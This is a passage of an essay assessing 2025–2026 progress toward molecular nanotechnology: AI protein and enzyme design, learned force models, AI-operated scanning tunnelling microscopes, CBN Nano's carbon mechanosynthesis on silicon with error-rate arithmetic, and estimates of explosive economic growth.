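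Protein design starts with the shape. The program RFdiffusion learned to remove random noise that had been added to the coordinates of known proteins, so when it starts from pure noise, it produces the backbone of a new protein. Another network chooses amino acids that should fold into that backbone. A structure predictor then predicts how each sequence will fold, and the designer discards any that seem likely to fold into a different shape.

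The laboratory test is cheap by the standards of nanotechnology. A company makes DNA that encodes the surviving designs, and bacteria use it to make the proteins. A team can test dozens of designs at the same time.

Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, are the most relevant case for MNT because they hold molecules in position while bonds form or break. According to *Of Revolutions and Roadblocks*, a 2025 review, early enzyme designers had to search natural proteins for one that could accommodate the chemical groups they wanted. The resulting enzymes were slow, and researchers had to improve them by directed evolution (repeated rounds of mutation and selection in the laboratory).

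Braun, Tripp and colleagues (2025), in *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding*, tried to make a good enzyme without those rounds. They took the four amino acids that carry out the reaction in an existing artificial enzyme, which splits a molecule called methodol in two. Their software, Riff-Diff, attached each amino acid to a short piece of protein, discarded combinations in which the pieces overlapped, and used RFdiffusion to build a complete protein around each remaining combination. It left room for the methodol by building the protein around a temporary helix and then deleting the helix.

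The team chose 36 designs and made 35. All 35 dissolved properly, 29 had roughly the intended shape and 32 showed some activity. The last figure overstates how well the designs worked, because for 22 of them the reaction was no faster than one of the four amino acids can achieve by itself in a water-repelling pocket, so the rest of the arrangement may have contributed little. Seven of the 35 did better.

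One in five is still a good result for proteins unlike any in nature. The best design speeds up the reaction about five million times, but it processes only one molecule every 28 seconds. A device in *Nanosystems* would complete about 28 million operations in that time.

Riff-Diff took the arrangement of the four amino acids from previous experiments and reproduced it very precisely. An earlier team had designed an enzyme with a different arrangement, and many rounds of directed evolution had replaced it with this one. Someone designing a tool to build diamond has no comparable stock of tested solutions.

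Other results are mixed. *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3*, which describes a later version of the program, reports that one of five proteins designed to bind a particular DNA sequence worked, and it bound fairly weakly. *Applications and limitations of AI tools in enzyme design*, a review from July 2026, reports that many designs still fail in the laboratory even though software predicted they would be stable.

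According to the same review, one of the new programs can predict structures containing amino acids that natural proteins don't use, but it covers only 29 of them, and training data are scarce. This problem will get worse along Drexler's route, because engineers who want stiffer materials will have to use more and more unnatural building blocks, which will take them further from the data that made protein design work.

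### Moving parts

A printer also needs parts that move on command. *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track* (2026) lists the moving devices designers have made from proteins so far, including hinges, switches, a rotor on an axle and a walker that steps in random directions. Other researchers have built motors from DNA and from small molecules. None of these machines matches a natural protein motor in speed, efficiency and ability to stay on its track. The hard part is coordination, because a walker has to grip with one foot, release another and shift its weight the right way, in the right order.

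In a clocked walker, the experimenter coordinates the feet. *Protein engineering*, a status report from July 2026, describes a design with three different feet. Small molecules in the surrounding liquid control which feet hold the track, and the experimenter moves the walker forward by supplying these molecules in the right order.

The walker's need for outside help could suit Drexler's printer quite well, because he wanted motors that could be controlled from outside. A biologist might see it as a limitation, since natural motors run on their own. But changing the liquid for every step is very slow. The walker also only has to stay on its track, whereas a printer would have to carry a building block to the right site and hold it still enough to bond there.

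The printer's frame could be made of DNA. In DNA origami, a chemist mixes one long strand with a couple of hundred short ones. Each short strand sticks to separate stretches of the long strand and pulls them together. Designers have managed without AI from the start because the pairing rules are simple (A pairs with T, and C with G). Open Philanthropy treats DNA origami as a "soft" pathway to atomically precise manufacturing, as opposed to the "hard" pathway of scanning probes.

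A typical DNA origami structure is about 100 nanometres across, and chemists can attach molecules to it at chosen points around six nanometres apart. This spacing is fine enough to arrange proteins, but it is as long as about 40 carbon–carbon bonds. DNA is also flexible and needs a salty liquid to hold its shape, so it could serve as scaffolding for early machines but not as a material for later ones.

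### Learned models of atomic forces

Designers of stiffer machines need to know how atoms push and pull on one another, which they can't learn from the pairing rules of DNA or the protein archive. Machine-learned force models can supply much of this information. These models are trained on a large set of quantum calculations, and they estimate the energy and forces from the positions of the atoms. *Universal Machine Learning Potential for Systems with Reduced Dimensionality* (2025) describes the best of them as about as accurate as the quantum calculations, while requiring a similar amount of computation to older models that treat bonds as springs.

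For mechanosynthesis, the important energy is that of the transition state, the arrangement of atoms at the top of the barrier between the starting materials and the product. *FragmentFlow* (2026) compares transition-state energies from a general-purpose force model called UMA with those from density functional theory. UMA took seconds where the standard methods took several hours, and it was accurate enough for the researchers to use it to refine and judge candidate transition states. People still had to assemble the reference calculations and check the model against them.

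Even with this speedup, some simulations remain impractical. Following a molecular machine through one microsecond takes a billion steps, which would require about 340,000 years at three hours per step and 32 years at one second per step. A designer who only needs the height of an energy barrier can run far fewer steps, and the new models could cut that calculation from a year to an afternoon.

The models have trouble with bond breaking because they can at best match the method they were trained on, and density functional theory is often unreliable for a half-broken bond, when two paired electrons start to separate. If the original calculation is wrong by 0.3 eV, a model that reproduces it perfectly has the same error. Developers can train on more accurate calculations, but those take too much computation for all but small groups of atoms.

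The other reason is that the models learn mostly from atoms at or near their resting positions, and a reaction moves atoms far from those positions. *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems* (Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2025) tested five general-purpose models on pure elements, with atoms both near their resting positions and far from them. Most models predicted the resting volumes of transition metals, such as iron, very well, but did much worse on the groups of metals that include sodium and calcium. Some models made it easier to search for stable structures but didn't get the energies right, so a smooth search doesn't prove that its answer is correct.

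This test didn't involve breaking bonds with a probe. Mechanosynthesis may well be harder for the models, because its tools often have an unpaired electron and are pressed against a surface, and most training sets probably contain few examples of such systems.

### MSEP

Drexler has also supported the Molecular Systems Engineering Platform (MSEP), a free, open-source tool for designing the later machines. It is built on a video-game engine, and users click atoms together and watch a simulation of how the structure moves. The MSEP Foundation's announcement, *The Molecular Systems Engineering Platform Now Available!* (2025), suggests a working Ferris wheel barely 30 nanometres tall.

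Nobody can make these structures, as Drexler says in *MSEP*. He wants people to explore them now because he expects the barriers to fall once AI becomes capable enough. He also warns that novices can easily design structures that violate the simulation's assumptions without noticing. Jones complained in 2005 that the software behind the famous pictures of gears had the same weakness. Version 1.0 of MSEP simulates how finished structures move, and quantum chemistry was only planned, so the program can show that a gear turns but not how to make it.

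### AI at the microscope

Moriarty's team on diamond lost much of its time to damaged probes and unclear images. Several groups have since given such work to AI.

Wu, Aapro and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Large-Scale Chemical Transformations on Surfaces*, automated a simple reaction, the removal of bromine atoms from a molecule on very cold gold. Their system, AutoOSS, takes an STM image, finds a suitable molecule, puts the tip beside it and applies a voltage. A neural network then uses a new image to classify the result as a success, no change or unclear. A second program uses these results to choose the next voltage and current through reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error with rewards.

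With random settings, the system succeeded on 34% of 150 molecules. Fixing the tip near the bond, a human idea, raised this to 43%. The learning program then worked through 328 molecules, and after the first 60 its success rate was 62%. Finally, the researchers picked one promising combination of voltage and current, which succeeded on 80% of 49 new molecules.

The improvement is real but somewhat fragile, since other settings that had worked before succeeded only 42% of the time when repeated. Wu and colleagues also counted a molecule as a success whether it lost one bromine atom or both, and the difference matters a great deal in atomically precise work. AutoOSS breaks bonds with electrons from the tip, so it doesn't perform mechanosynthesis in the strict sense.

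Later systems are more selective. *Deep learning driving autonomous molecular reactions with single-bond selectivity*, first posted in 2025, describes one that removes bromine atoms from a four-bromine molecule in a chosen order and can follow four different sequences. *When Organic Chemistry Meets Surface Science* (2026) mentions another in which AI guided a probe through the reactions needed to make triangulenes (triangular fragments of graphene).

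AutoOSS depended on a lot of human work. Experts had to label thousands of images before it could recognise its results, and people also wrote the routine that repairs the tip. Repairing a tip usually takes judgement, because the operator has to infer the arrangement of the tip's atoms from the images.

In July 2026 researchers at Boston College gave this job to general-purpose language models (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*). They connected the models to an STM through software that let the models read measurements and issue a limited set of commands. First the researchers showed the system how to reshape a tip by tapping it on the sample or applying a voltage pulse, and corrected its mistakes. The system kept notes on what it learned.

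The researchers then damaged a tip on purpose and left GPT-5.6 Sol to repair it. Without any human messages, the model took 71 minutes to produce a tip that showed individual atoms. Claude Opus 5 did the same with another tip in 116 minutes, although the motor that moves the tip across the sample had jammed. The researchers had told it about the jam, so it moved the tip in smaller stages and checked each one. A weaker model, GPT-5.4 mini, received the same instructions and failed. This is weak evidence because each model had only one run, but it suggests that general improvements in AI carry over to laboratory work.

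More intelligence wouldn't have removed the need for trial and error. While repairing the tip, Claude Opus 5 applied two identical five-volt pulses, each lasting a thousandth of a second. The first made the tip worse and the second sharpened it. Nobody could have predicted this, because the result depends on an arrangement of atoms that the instrument can't show.

The failures mostly involved things the models could not observe directly. When the motor first jammed, nobody told the model, which guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the glue and commanded longer moves. At one point, even after the researchers had disclosed the jam and raised the motor's voltage, 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres. In another test, the researchers secretly bent a tip. The model detected a problem and eventually gave up, but never identified the cause. A human expert then took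 over and couldn't get a proper image with that tip either.

One run failed after 222 minutes because the model couldn't find a clean patch of sample. A researcher rotated the sample holder by hand, which the software couldn't do, and the model finished 29 minutes later. This is roughly the division of labour between software and people that titotal expected in 2023. The models' main method also wouldn't have helped Moriarty's team on diamond.

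### Automated laboratories

Fully automating a laboratory would also require automating the choice of what to measure. In *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control*, Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) gave a microscope a single instruction, to find out how the pattern of electrical domains in a ceramic affects how those domains switch. Domains are regions in which the electric polarisation points the same way, and a voltage can switch them by reversing it.

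The researchers used language models to decide which features mattered, what to measure next and when to stop. Conventional programs did the calculations, picked the exact coordinates and operated the instrument within fixed safety limits. The system scanned an area 15 micrometres wide, ruled out about a quarter of it as unreliable and tested 13 locations.

The system also identified that its data couldn't fully answer the question. In the area it had scanned, the direction of polarisation was correlated with the distance to the nearest domain boundary, so it couldn't separate their effects. A careless researcher might have missed that. But an operator had set up the instrument, people had supplied the sample, and the system only had to take measurements, not make anything.

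Other automated laboratories do handle chemicals. *Autonomous closed-loop mechanistic investigation of molecular electrochemistry via automation* (2024) describes one inside a sealed box free of oxygen and moisture. It runs electrical tests on mixtures of a cobalt compound and various other molecules, and a neural network uses the results to classify the reaction mechanism as one of five standard types. A laboratory for mechanosynthesis would need to combine this kind of chemical handling with an atomically sharp probe in a vacuum, and nobody has automated the whole process.

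### Whether success with proteins will carry over

Protein designers started with the archive of about 170,000 structures used to train AlphaFold. Their tests are also cheap, partly because cells can make billions of identical molecules from one gene. Braun and colleagues could measure how fast their enzymes worked from the glow of the product. A mechanosynthesis experiment usually yields one product, a few atoms in size, that only the microscope can detect. No large archive of such experiments exists, and Cowie and colleagues made only 197 attempts at placing carbon pairs on silicon.

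AI could help fill the gap by collecting data itself. AutoOSS takes 42 seconds per image and about eight seconds per pulse. An automated microscope that made one attempt every three minutes, day and night, would record 170,000 in just under a year, and ten microscopes would take about five weeks. A good program could also choose each attempt for what it would reveal, whereas the experiments in the protein archive were not planned around the needs of an AI.

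But 170,000 attempts at one reaction are much less useful than 170,000 different structures. A useful archive would have to cover many tools, surfaces and reactions, and chemists would have to make new molecules for most of them. The microscopes would also stop occasionally for an hour or two of tip repair, or longer if something jammed.

AI can generate some of its training data without a microscope. In *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues aimed to identify the products of a reaction on copper without labelling any images of it. Their software predicted which products the starting molecule was likely to form, scattered them across simulated surfaces and drew the results to look like STM images. A neural network trained on these pictures then analysed real STM images.

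It reached an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1 on real images. The score combines the share of its identifications that were correct with the share of molecules it found. About an hour of computing was enough to reach 0.85. Crude pictures that drew atoms as spheres worked better than pictures based on quantum calculations, probably because the software could produce a greater variety of them. This approach would have spared Wu and colleagues much of their labelling.

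The method still relied on earlier experiments. The software learned the style from real images of other molecules, and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.87 when He and colleagues increased the number of images from 50 to about 660. It also needed a program trained on known chemical reactions to narrow the possible products to 15. When the researchers let it consider all of the more than 5,000 conceivable products, its score fell to zero. In mechanosynthesis, experimenters are often trying to find out which products are likely.

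It is also unclear how much calendar time AI saves at the microscope. Cheng and colleagues say that preparing a tip can take an expert hours, so 71 or 116 minutes is competitive but not dramatically faster. The immediate gain is that one physicist could supervise several microscopes and let them run overnight, which helps when experiments can run in parallel. To shorten a series in which each experiment depends on the one before, AI would have to make many of the experiments unnecessary, as protein designers have begun to do with rounds of directed evolution.

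## 2025 to 2026: the first mechanosynthesis on silicon

AI played almost no part in the experiments that have come closest to achieving MNT. They came from CBN Nano Technologies, whose history goes back to 2008, when Moriarty began his work on diamond.

In a June 2008 letter that the Foresight Institute published in *research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle complained that there had been "zero years" of intense research on diamond-like nanomachines, but added that funding was just beginning. The computational chemist Damian Allis joined Nanofactory Corporation that year, as he recounts in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* on his website, Somewhereville. Canadian Bank Note, which produces currency and passports, bought the company in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies.

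The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) promised $40 million towards a $220 million project, both in Canadian dollars. The project was to be the world's first atomically precise manufacturing "on a commercial scale". Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, described it as a five-year effort. According to the Ottawa Business Journal's *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills*, the banknote printer hoped to hide microscopic material, detectable only with a special scanner, in currency and documents.

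The project's five years ran to 2024, and its first public experiment came in August 2025. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) explains that the company had been filing patent applications instead of submitting papers. Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* also lists a proposal for a complete development programme, which they wrote in 2008 but did not publish until 2025. So when Snodin and titotal estimated the field's progress in 2022 and 2023, they had little except patents to judge one of its best-funded projects by.

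### Inverted-mode STM

An STM image depends on the shapes of both the probe and the surface. Usually the probe is much sharper, so the image shows the surface. If the probe is broad and flat and a tall, narrow molecule stands on the surface, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and the image shows the probe. CBN's researchers do this on purpose and call the method inverted-mode STM.

To make the probe, Barrera and colleagues etched a silicon pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall and heated it to 1,200 °C for five minutes. The heating cleaned the tip and left a flat terrace of silicon atoms tens of nanometres across. They could repeat the treatment at least a dozen times. They had earlier tried to form flat silicon probes inside the microscope by pressing the tip into the surface and applying high voltages, which took from a few hours to a month.

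The tools are molecules scattered over a second, flat piece of silicon. Each is close to a diamondoid in the chemist's sense, with a rigid cage like that of adamantane but a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Three short legs bond to the silicon and hold the cage upright. Two carbon atoms stick up from the germanium, and an iodine atom caps them to stop them from reacting too early.

The product grows on the probe, and the surface below holds a supply of tool molecules. As the probe passes over a tool molecule, the tunnelling current traces the atoms on the probe's terrace. Thanabalasingam (2026), in *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*, calls these molecules "mini-tips". Each upright molecule gives its own image of the same terrace, so the operator can use one molecule for a reaction and a fresh one to inspect the result.

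This largely solves the problem of the unknown probe tip. Chemists synthesise the tool molecules, so the researchers know where the atoms in them are, and the images show the arrangement of atoms on the probe. Molecules that land badly give poor images, so the operator can avoid them. Some tools still abruptly stop giving a usable image during a scan or a reaction, and Barrera and colleagues do not know what happens to them.

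### Removing hydrogen

Bare silicon is very reactive, so Barrera and colleagues covered the probe's terrace with hydrogen. They stripped the iodine from a tool, lined up the exposed carbon with a chosen hydrogen atom and brought the two together with the voltage at zero. When they pulled the two apart, the hydrogen came away with the tool.

All 27 successes in the 28 trials removed a single hydrogen atom, but only 20 removed the intended one. In the one outright failure, the tool broke between approaches, and the next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area. The researchers then tried to remove a second atom beside the first. They removed a single atom in all 24 attempts and got the pattern they wanted in 21.

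The chemistry was therefore more reliable than the aim. Some misses are easy to fix, because the operator can move a gap in the hydrogen layer to the neighbouring silicon atom by scanning over it. The gaps also sometimes move on their own.

### One carbon transfer

Placing carbon starts with the same hydrogen-covered terrace. Cowie and colleagues first remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough between two rows of silicon atoms, leaving a pair of reactive sites. They use voltage pulses for this step, so it isn't mechanosynthesis. They could remove the hydrogen mechanically, but pulses are quicker. Barrera and colleagues used pulses lasting a fiftieth of a second.

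The operator then moves the tool away from the building site and raises the voltage until the iodine cap comes off. The distance keeps loose iodine from contaminating the site. The image becomes less sharp, which confirms that the cap has gone.

Next the operator centres the tool's bare carbon pair under the two reactive sites, sets the voltage to zero and switches off the controller that normally adjusts the probe's height. With no current flowing, only the motion of the probe can drive the reaction. The probe approaches the tool, retracts and takes an image. If nothing has changed, it approaches again, 0.05 nanometres deeper, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair.

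At some depth the image changes, because the tool has lost its carbon, leaving bare germanium at the top. The operator moves to an unused tool and takes a close-up of the site, which should show the carbon pair lying across the trough.

Simulations by Cowie and colleagues suggest that one end of the pair bonds to a reactive silicon atom during the approach. During the retraction, they suggest, the bond between the carbon and the germanium breaks, and the loose end swings over to the second reactive site. The motor that pulls the two sides apart supplies the energy to break the bond. Mann and colleagues also relied on the weakness of germanium–carbon bonds in their 2004 simulations of building diamond, where the tool let go only one time in five.

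Calculation alone would have been a poor guide to the outcome on silicon too. Cowie and colleagues calculated that breaking the germanium–carbon bond takes 5.200 eV and the new silicon–carbon bond 5.139 eV, which slightly favours the carbon staying on the tool. The difference is far too small to trust, and in the experiments the germanium bond tended to break. An AI that designed tools from such calculations might have rejected this tool.

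### Patterns and chains

Cowie and colleagues repeated the procedure with fresh tools to place nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X. They also placed a carbon pair on top of an existing one to make a chain of four carbon atoms. Their most complicated structure, two such chains side by side, takes four transfers to build.

| Transfer | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
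| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

In nine of the 351 attempts, the tool pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom instead of leaving its carbon. The last transfer also produced the same wrong structure more than once. Cowie and colleagues suspect that the incoming carbon bonded to the neighboring finished chain, or that the new chain bonded to it after the transfer. The last transfer was attempted only 32 times, so its lower success rate could be partly bad luck. But if crowding is the cause, that is worrying for building solids, because their interiors are as crowded as a structure can get.

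The microscope shows only bumps and hollows, so the researchers have to infer what they have made. For the carbon pairs, they have a good independent check. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) let the two gases settle on bare silicon and used electrons from an ordinary STM probe to knock off their hydrogen. This should leave carbon pairs, and one of the three resulting shapes matched the structure from the mechanical transfers. The method can't place a pair at a chosen site, because each pair forms wherever a gas molecule landed.

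Nobody had reported the four-carbon chain before, so its identification depends more on simulation. The simulated image has a fine detail that the real one lacks, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution. They also calculated that this structure is more than 2 eV lower in energy than any alternative they considered, a large margin.

All of this happened at 4 kelvin, about −269 °C. The carbon pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at that temperature.

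### A tool for removing silicon

The same tool did much worse on bare silicon. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. The three silicon-silicon bonds holding a surface atom can break one at a time, and each takes only about 2.2 to 2.6 eV to break, less than half as much as the bond at either end of the carbon pair.

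The count of 107 includes carbon left in any position, whereas Cowie and colleagues' 184 includes only carbon left in the intended one, so comparing the two numbers understates how much the hydrogen layer helped. On bare silicon, uncertainty about the carbon's position limited Blue and colleagues to about five operations in a row when they wanted a particular structure.

The researchers then designed a tool to remove silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule could attach to the surface in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin, and never left its carbon behind. Because the legs changed too, the comparison doesn't prove that replacing the germanium alone caused the difference in results, but the bond energies make that the likelier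 explanation.

The success at 77 kelvin means the method can use liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper than liquid helium. It also shows that the reaction can tolerate more thermal motion, though 77 kelvin is still −196 °C.

Every attempt removed silicon, but some also dislodged a second silicon atom, which stayed loose on the surface. In one such case, Blue and colleagues spotted the extra atom and removed it with another tool, leaving the structure they had intended. They call this a preliminary form of error correction. They also removed about ten atoms in sequence to make an L-shaped hole.

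### How errors add up

If each step succeeds or fails independently and nobody repairs the failures, the chance of a perfect product is the product of the individual success rates. For the two four-carbon chains, that is

0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70

If the site is correctly prepared, about seven in ten attempts would succeed. This is fine for research, because the operator can start again elsewhere on the terrace, but the chance of success falls quickly as sequences get longer.

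| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.4% (first carbon pair) | 51% | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Repairing failed steps would make long builds more likely to succeed. If each step works 93.4% of the time, and the operator notices every failure and can undo nine out of ten, a 100-step build succeeds about half the time. If the operator can undo 99 out of 100, it succeeds 94% of the time. Inverted-mode STM is well suited to noticing failures because the procedure already includes an inspection after each approach. Undoing them may be harder. A misplaced carbon atom bonds to silicon more strongly than silicon atoms bond to one another, so pulling on it could tear a hole in the surface.

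The results also provide very little evidence about whether mechanosynthesis can reach the error rates that a nanofactory would need. After 163 silicon removals without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Drexler's figure was one error in a trillion operations. Demonstrating that directly would take about three trillion operations without an error, which is impossible with one microscope.

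### From 18 atoms to a microgram

A microgram of carbon contains about 5 × 10¹⁶ atoms, almost three quadrillion times as many as the 18 carbon atoms in the X. As diamond, it would be a cube less than a tenth of a millimetre across. The record would reach a microgram in about 2077 if it doubled every year, or in a little over four years if it doubled every month.

Cowie and colleagues do not report how long a transfer takes, but their procedure allows a rough estimate. The operator takes an image at the start, after preparing the site, after removing the iodine and after each approach, then a close-up at the end. Barrera and colleagues' example of removing hydrogen took four approaches. A carbon transfer with the same number would need eight images, or between five and six minutes at AutoOSS's rate of 42 seconds per image. The operator must also find a good tool and line it up, so ten minutes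 per transfer is a fairly optimistic guess.

At that rate, one microscope would need about 480 billion years to place a microgram of carbon, two atoms at a time. Even a single device from *Nanosystems* would need about 800 years. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) therefore combines many small fabricators.

Even the first of those fabricators would be very hard to build. The manipulator arm in *Nanosystems* has four million atoms. If they were all carbon and the operator could place them in pairs, building the arm would take two million transfers, or 38 years of uninterrupted work at ten minutes each. At the present error rate, about 130,000 of the transfers would go wrong.

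The supply of tools is another limit, because each tool molecule can deliver its carbon only once. The images of the terrace can be up to 100 nanometres across and mustn't overlap much, so the tools must be well apart. At one usable tool per 100-nanometre square, a square centimetre of silicon holds about 10 billion. Even if the microscope could reach them all, they would deliver less than a millionth of a microgram of carbon. A nanofactory would have to reload its tools, which the company has yet to demonstrate.

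### What AI contributed

The papers mention AI mainly in describing how they were written. Blue and colleagues report that they used Microsoft Copilot to simulate peer reviewers' comments on their draft, and that they did not use AI to draft any text or figures. The simulations in all three papers used conventional quantum chemistry, without the machine-learned force models that other chemists now use.

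gene-h (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon*, started a discussion of the carbon results on the technology forum Hacker News. A user called jeremybarton, apparently the Jeremy Barton who is a co-author of the papers, wrote there that "we didn't need AI to start down the path". Clark (2026), in *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, had long wondered whether AI or nanotechnology would come first, and concluded about four years ago that it was AI.

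These experiments therefore don't test the speed-up claim. They do show that people could get this far without much help from AI, although it took them from 2008 to 2026.

Much of the remaining routine looks suitable for automation. The operator recognises a good molecule, lines it up, approaches in fixed steps and compares images. AI systems already do similar things on other surfaces. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that can manipulate individual molecules. Every transfer at CBN also produces images from before and after a known operation, which are data well suited to training a learning program. But the company treats its data as intellectual property, so outsiders can't train on them without its agreement.

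### Which objections the results answer

Allis says the results resolve a feasibility debate that had lasted more than three decades. That is right about the chemistry. Smalley considered sticky fingers a fundamental problem, but CBN's tools have now released their carbon hundreds of times. He also thought that precise chemistry of this kind needed water, but these reactions took place in a vacuum. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* similarly concludes that in these limited systems his "fingers" were design problems. Biostasis is a cryonics publication and has reasons to welcome the news, since people who have their bodies frozen are counting on something like MNT to repair them, but its judgement on this point is sound.

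Smalley's remark about a short list of reactions has held up better. The three papers add four mechanical reactions to the list: removing hydrogen from silicon, removing silicon, attaching a carbon pair to silicon, and attaching one carbon pair to another. The change of tool in June is encouraging because it shows chemists can adjust a reaction by design. But four reactions are a small fraction of the number a factory would need.

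In 2006, the National Research Council had no experiments by which to judge Drexler's factory. It would have some now, but they wouldn't help it predict the factory's eventual speed or efficiency. CBN has done the scanning-probe experiments that Jones asked for, but most of his challenges remain unaddressed. Nobody has learned anything from the experiments about friction between moving parts, how to design a motor, or how to make a valve that keeps contaminants out. The company also hasn't built anything on diamond, the material that Moriarty's team tried without success.

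Outside readers were impressed but expected a long wait. Future Timeline (2026) called the larger applications a distant goal. On Hacker News, the user adrian_b said any practical use was more than a decade away. Another user, MarkusQ, compared the work to the crystal-and-wire detectors in early radios, crude forerunners of modern semiconductor devices, and thought it might be "a parlor trick forever" or the humble beginnings of mechanosynthesis.

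### What is still missing

Barton, if it was him, said the next problem was the shortage of manipulators. He saw two ways to get many more. Atomically precise tools might build manipulators that copy themselves, or engineers might start with cruder ones made from proteins, DNA origami or nanoelectronics and use those to build better ones. The second is close to the route Drexler prefers, so the two approaches to MNT may converge.

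The company also has to build upward from the surface. The X is a single layer, and both ends of each four-carbon chain are attached to the silicon. A machine part needs many layers, with bonds between them in all directions, and each layer has to be stable while incomplete. Blue, Ahmed and colleagues state in the 2026 conference abstract *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication* that the method could work on surfaces other than silicon, which would matter to anyone who still hopes to build with diamond.

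According to Biostasis, conference abstracts indicate that the company's next step is to place carbon groups that include hydrogen. If a carbon pair has hydrogen at only one end, the operator will have to control which way it points, which doesn't matter for a bare pair because its ends are identical. As of December 2026, *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) still describes the nanofactory as a long-term goal.

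## 2025 to 2026: estimates of explosive growth without nanotechnology

A nanofactory is still a distant prospect, so it matters whether the economy could grow explosively without one. Past growth rates are a rough guide that doesn't depend on any particular technology. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the past two million years into three periods, each with its own steady growth rate. The economy doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting period and every 909 years in the farming period. In Hanson's preferred version of the model, it doubles every 6.3 years in the industrial period.

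Each new mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the last. Hanson estimated that a fourth mode with a similar jump would have a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He mentions nanotechnology only in passing, as something others think could make growth even faster.

The range is narrow only because three earlier jumps happen to be similar, and one of them compares two very different things, the growth of animal brains and the spread of human hunters. The starting point, a doubling time of 6.3 years, is also doubtful because the world economy has never doubled that quickly. Hanson explained the gap by supposing that industry was still replacing the older economy and would become the larger part in about 2020. But at recent rates the world economy still takes about 23 years to double.

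In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson later predicted a doubling time of a week to a month, reasoning that output now doubles every 15 years and that earlier transitions made growth 60 to 250 times faster. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives a range of about three weeks to three months. A simpler version of his 1998 model gives four possible doubling times, from 0.05 years to 4 years. The longest implies growth of 19% a year, which would be extraordinary but falls short of the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth. The simpler version was also more accurate in a test using data only up to 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, while Hanson's preferred version predicted 22-fold. The actual increase was 37-fold.

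The pattern doesn't show what will cause the next jump. Hanson expects it to be AI, and his argument doesn't require AI to be smarter than people. In a blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he estimates that factories could double their capital in a few weeks to a few months. But nobody can produce new workers that quickly, and machines are little use without them. If machines could do the workers' jobs, factories could produce labor as well as capital.

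He is much less impressed by nanotechnology. He argued in IEEE Spectrum that even a radical version would only make manufacturing capital much cheaper, and manufacturing is less than 10% of the US economy, whereas wages are about two thirds of income in rich countries. That seems too dismissive, since a nanofactory could also make solar panels, building materials and computers. But if people had to design, install and run everything it made, the supply of people would soon limit growth. Explosive growth might therefore require automated labour but not MNT.

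*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) argued that a new technology can switch the economy to much faster growth only if it greatly raises the return on investment. People's impatience limits how much they save when returns are modest, but when returns are very high, only the world's wealth limits how much they invest. The important number for robots is therefore how long a robot factory would take to pay for another one.

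### From AI-directed workers to self-copying factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tried to estimate that number in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect physical production to speed up in three stages, the last of which is nanotechnology.

In the first stage, AI tells human workers what to do. A worker might wear a camera and a microphone so that the AI could watch the job and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could also double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to a tenfold increase in physical output.

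If the increase took less than nine years, physical output would grow by more than 30% a year before any robot factory had copied itself. The estimate of a threefold gain from better-run firms is probably too high. Some firms look productive because they can charge more or have a good location, and AI can't give every firm those advantages. If only a third of the gain were achievable, the total increase would be a little under sevenfold and would have to happen in about seven years for growth to reach 30% a year.

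Human workers can only get so efficient, so the second stage replaces them with robots. As in Drexler's factory, no single machine has to copy itself, as long as the factories together can make everything they contain.

To estimate how fast growth could be, Davidson and Hadshar compared the value American manufacturers added in 2022, $2.6 trillion, with the physical capital they used, $5.4 trillion. (Their note gives both figures in billions, but private equipment and structures in the whole US economy are worth about $27 trillion, so the unit has to be trillions.) At that rate, manufacturers need 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years, to produce new equipment worth as much as the capital they use.

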